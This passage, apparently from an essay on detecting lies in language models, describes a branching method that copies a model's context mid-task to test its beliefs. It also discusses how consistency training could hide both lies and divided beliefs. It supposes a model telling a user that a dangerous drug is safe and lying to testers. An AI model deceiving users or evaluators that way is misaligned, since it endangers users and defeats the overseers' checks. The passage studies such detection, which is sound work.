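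Smolin and Wilder's branching method is a practical way to do this with answers. A tester can stop a model partway through a task, copy the whole text so far, and ask the copy what it believes or what it would bet. The copy has the same reasoning in its context, so its answer is better evidence than one from a new conversation. For the strongest models, asking for one probability recovered more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of asking all the other questions. If the copy says that a drug is dangerous and the original then tells the user that it's safe, the contradiction is much less likely to come from a division between contexts and more likely to be a lie. The question still changes the context a little, and a model that wanted to deceive could lie to the tester too.

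Written-out reasoning also makes some contradictions harder to excuse. When a model writes that a claim is false and then asserts it a few lines later, it has both statements in its input, so it can't have failed to connect them the way Smith failed to connect the match and the petrol tank. It may still have made a mistake, or its answer may not have come from the written reasoning.

Training for consistency could make both lying and divided beliefs harder to detect, because it rewards answers that match and so removes the contradictions that testers rely on. If the training also changes the information that guides the model's actions, the model becomes more honest as well as more consistent. If it changes only the answers, the model will give the same account of itself in every conversation, and that account may still be wrong about what the model does.
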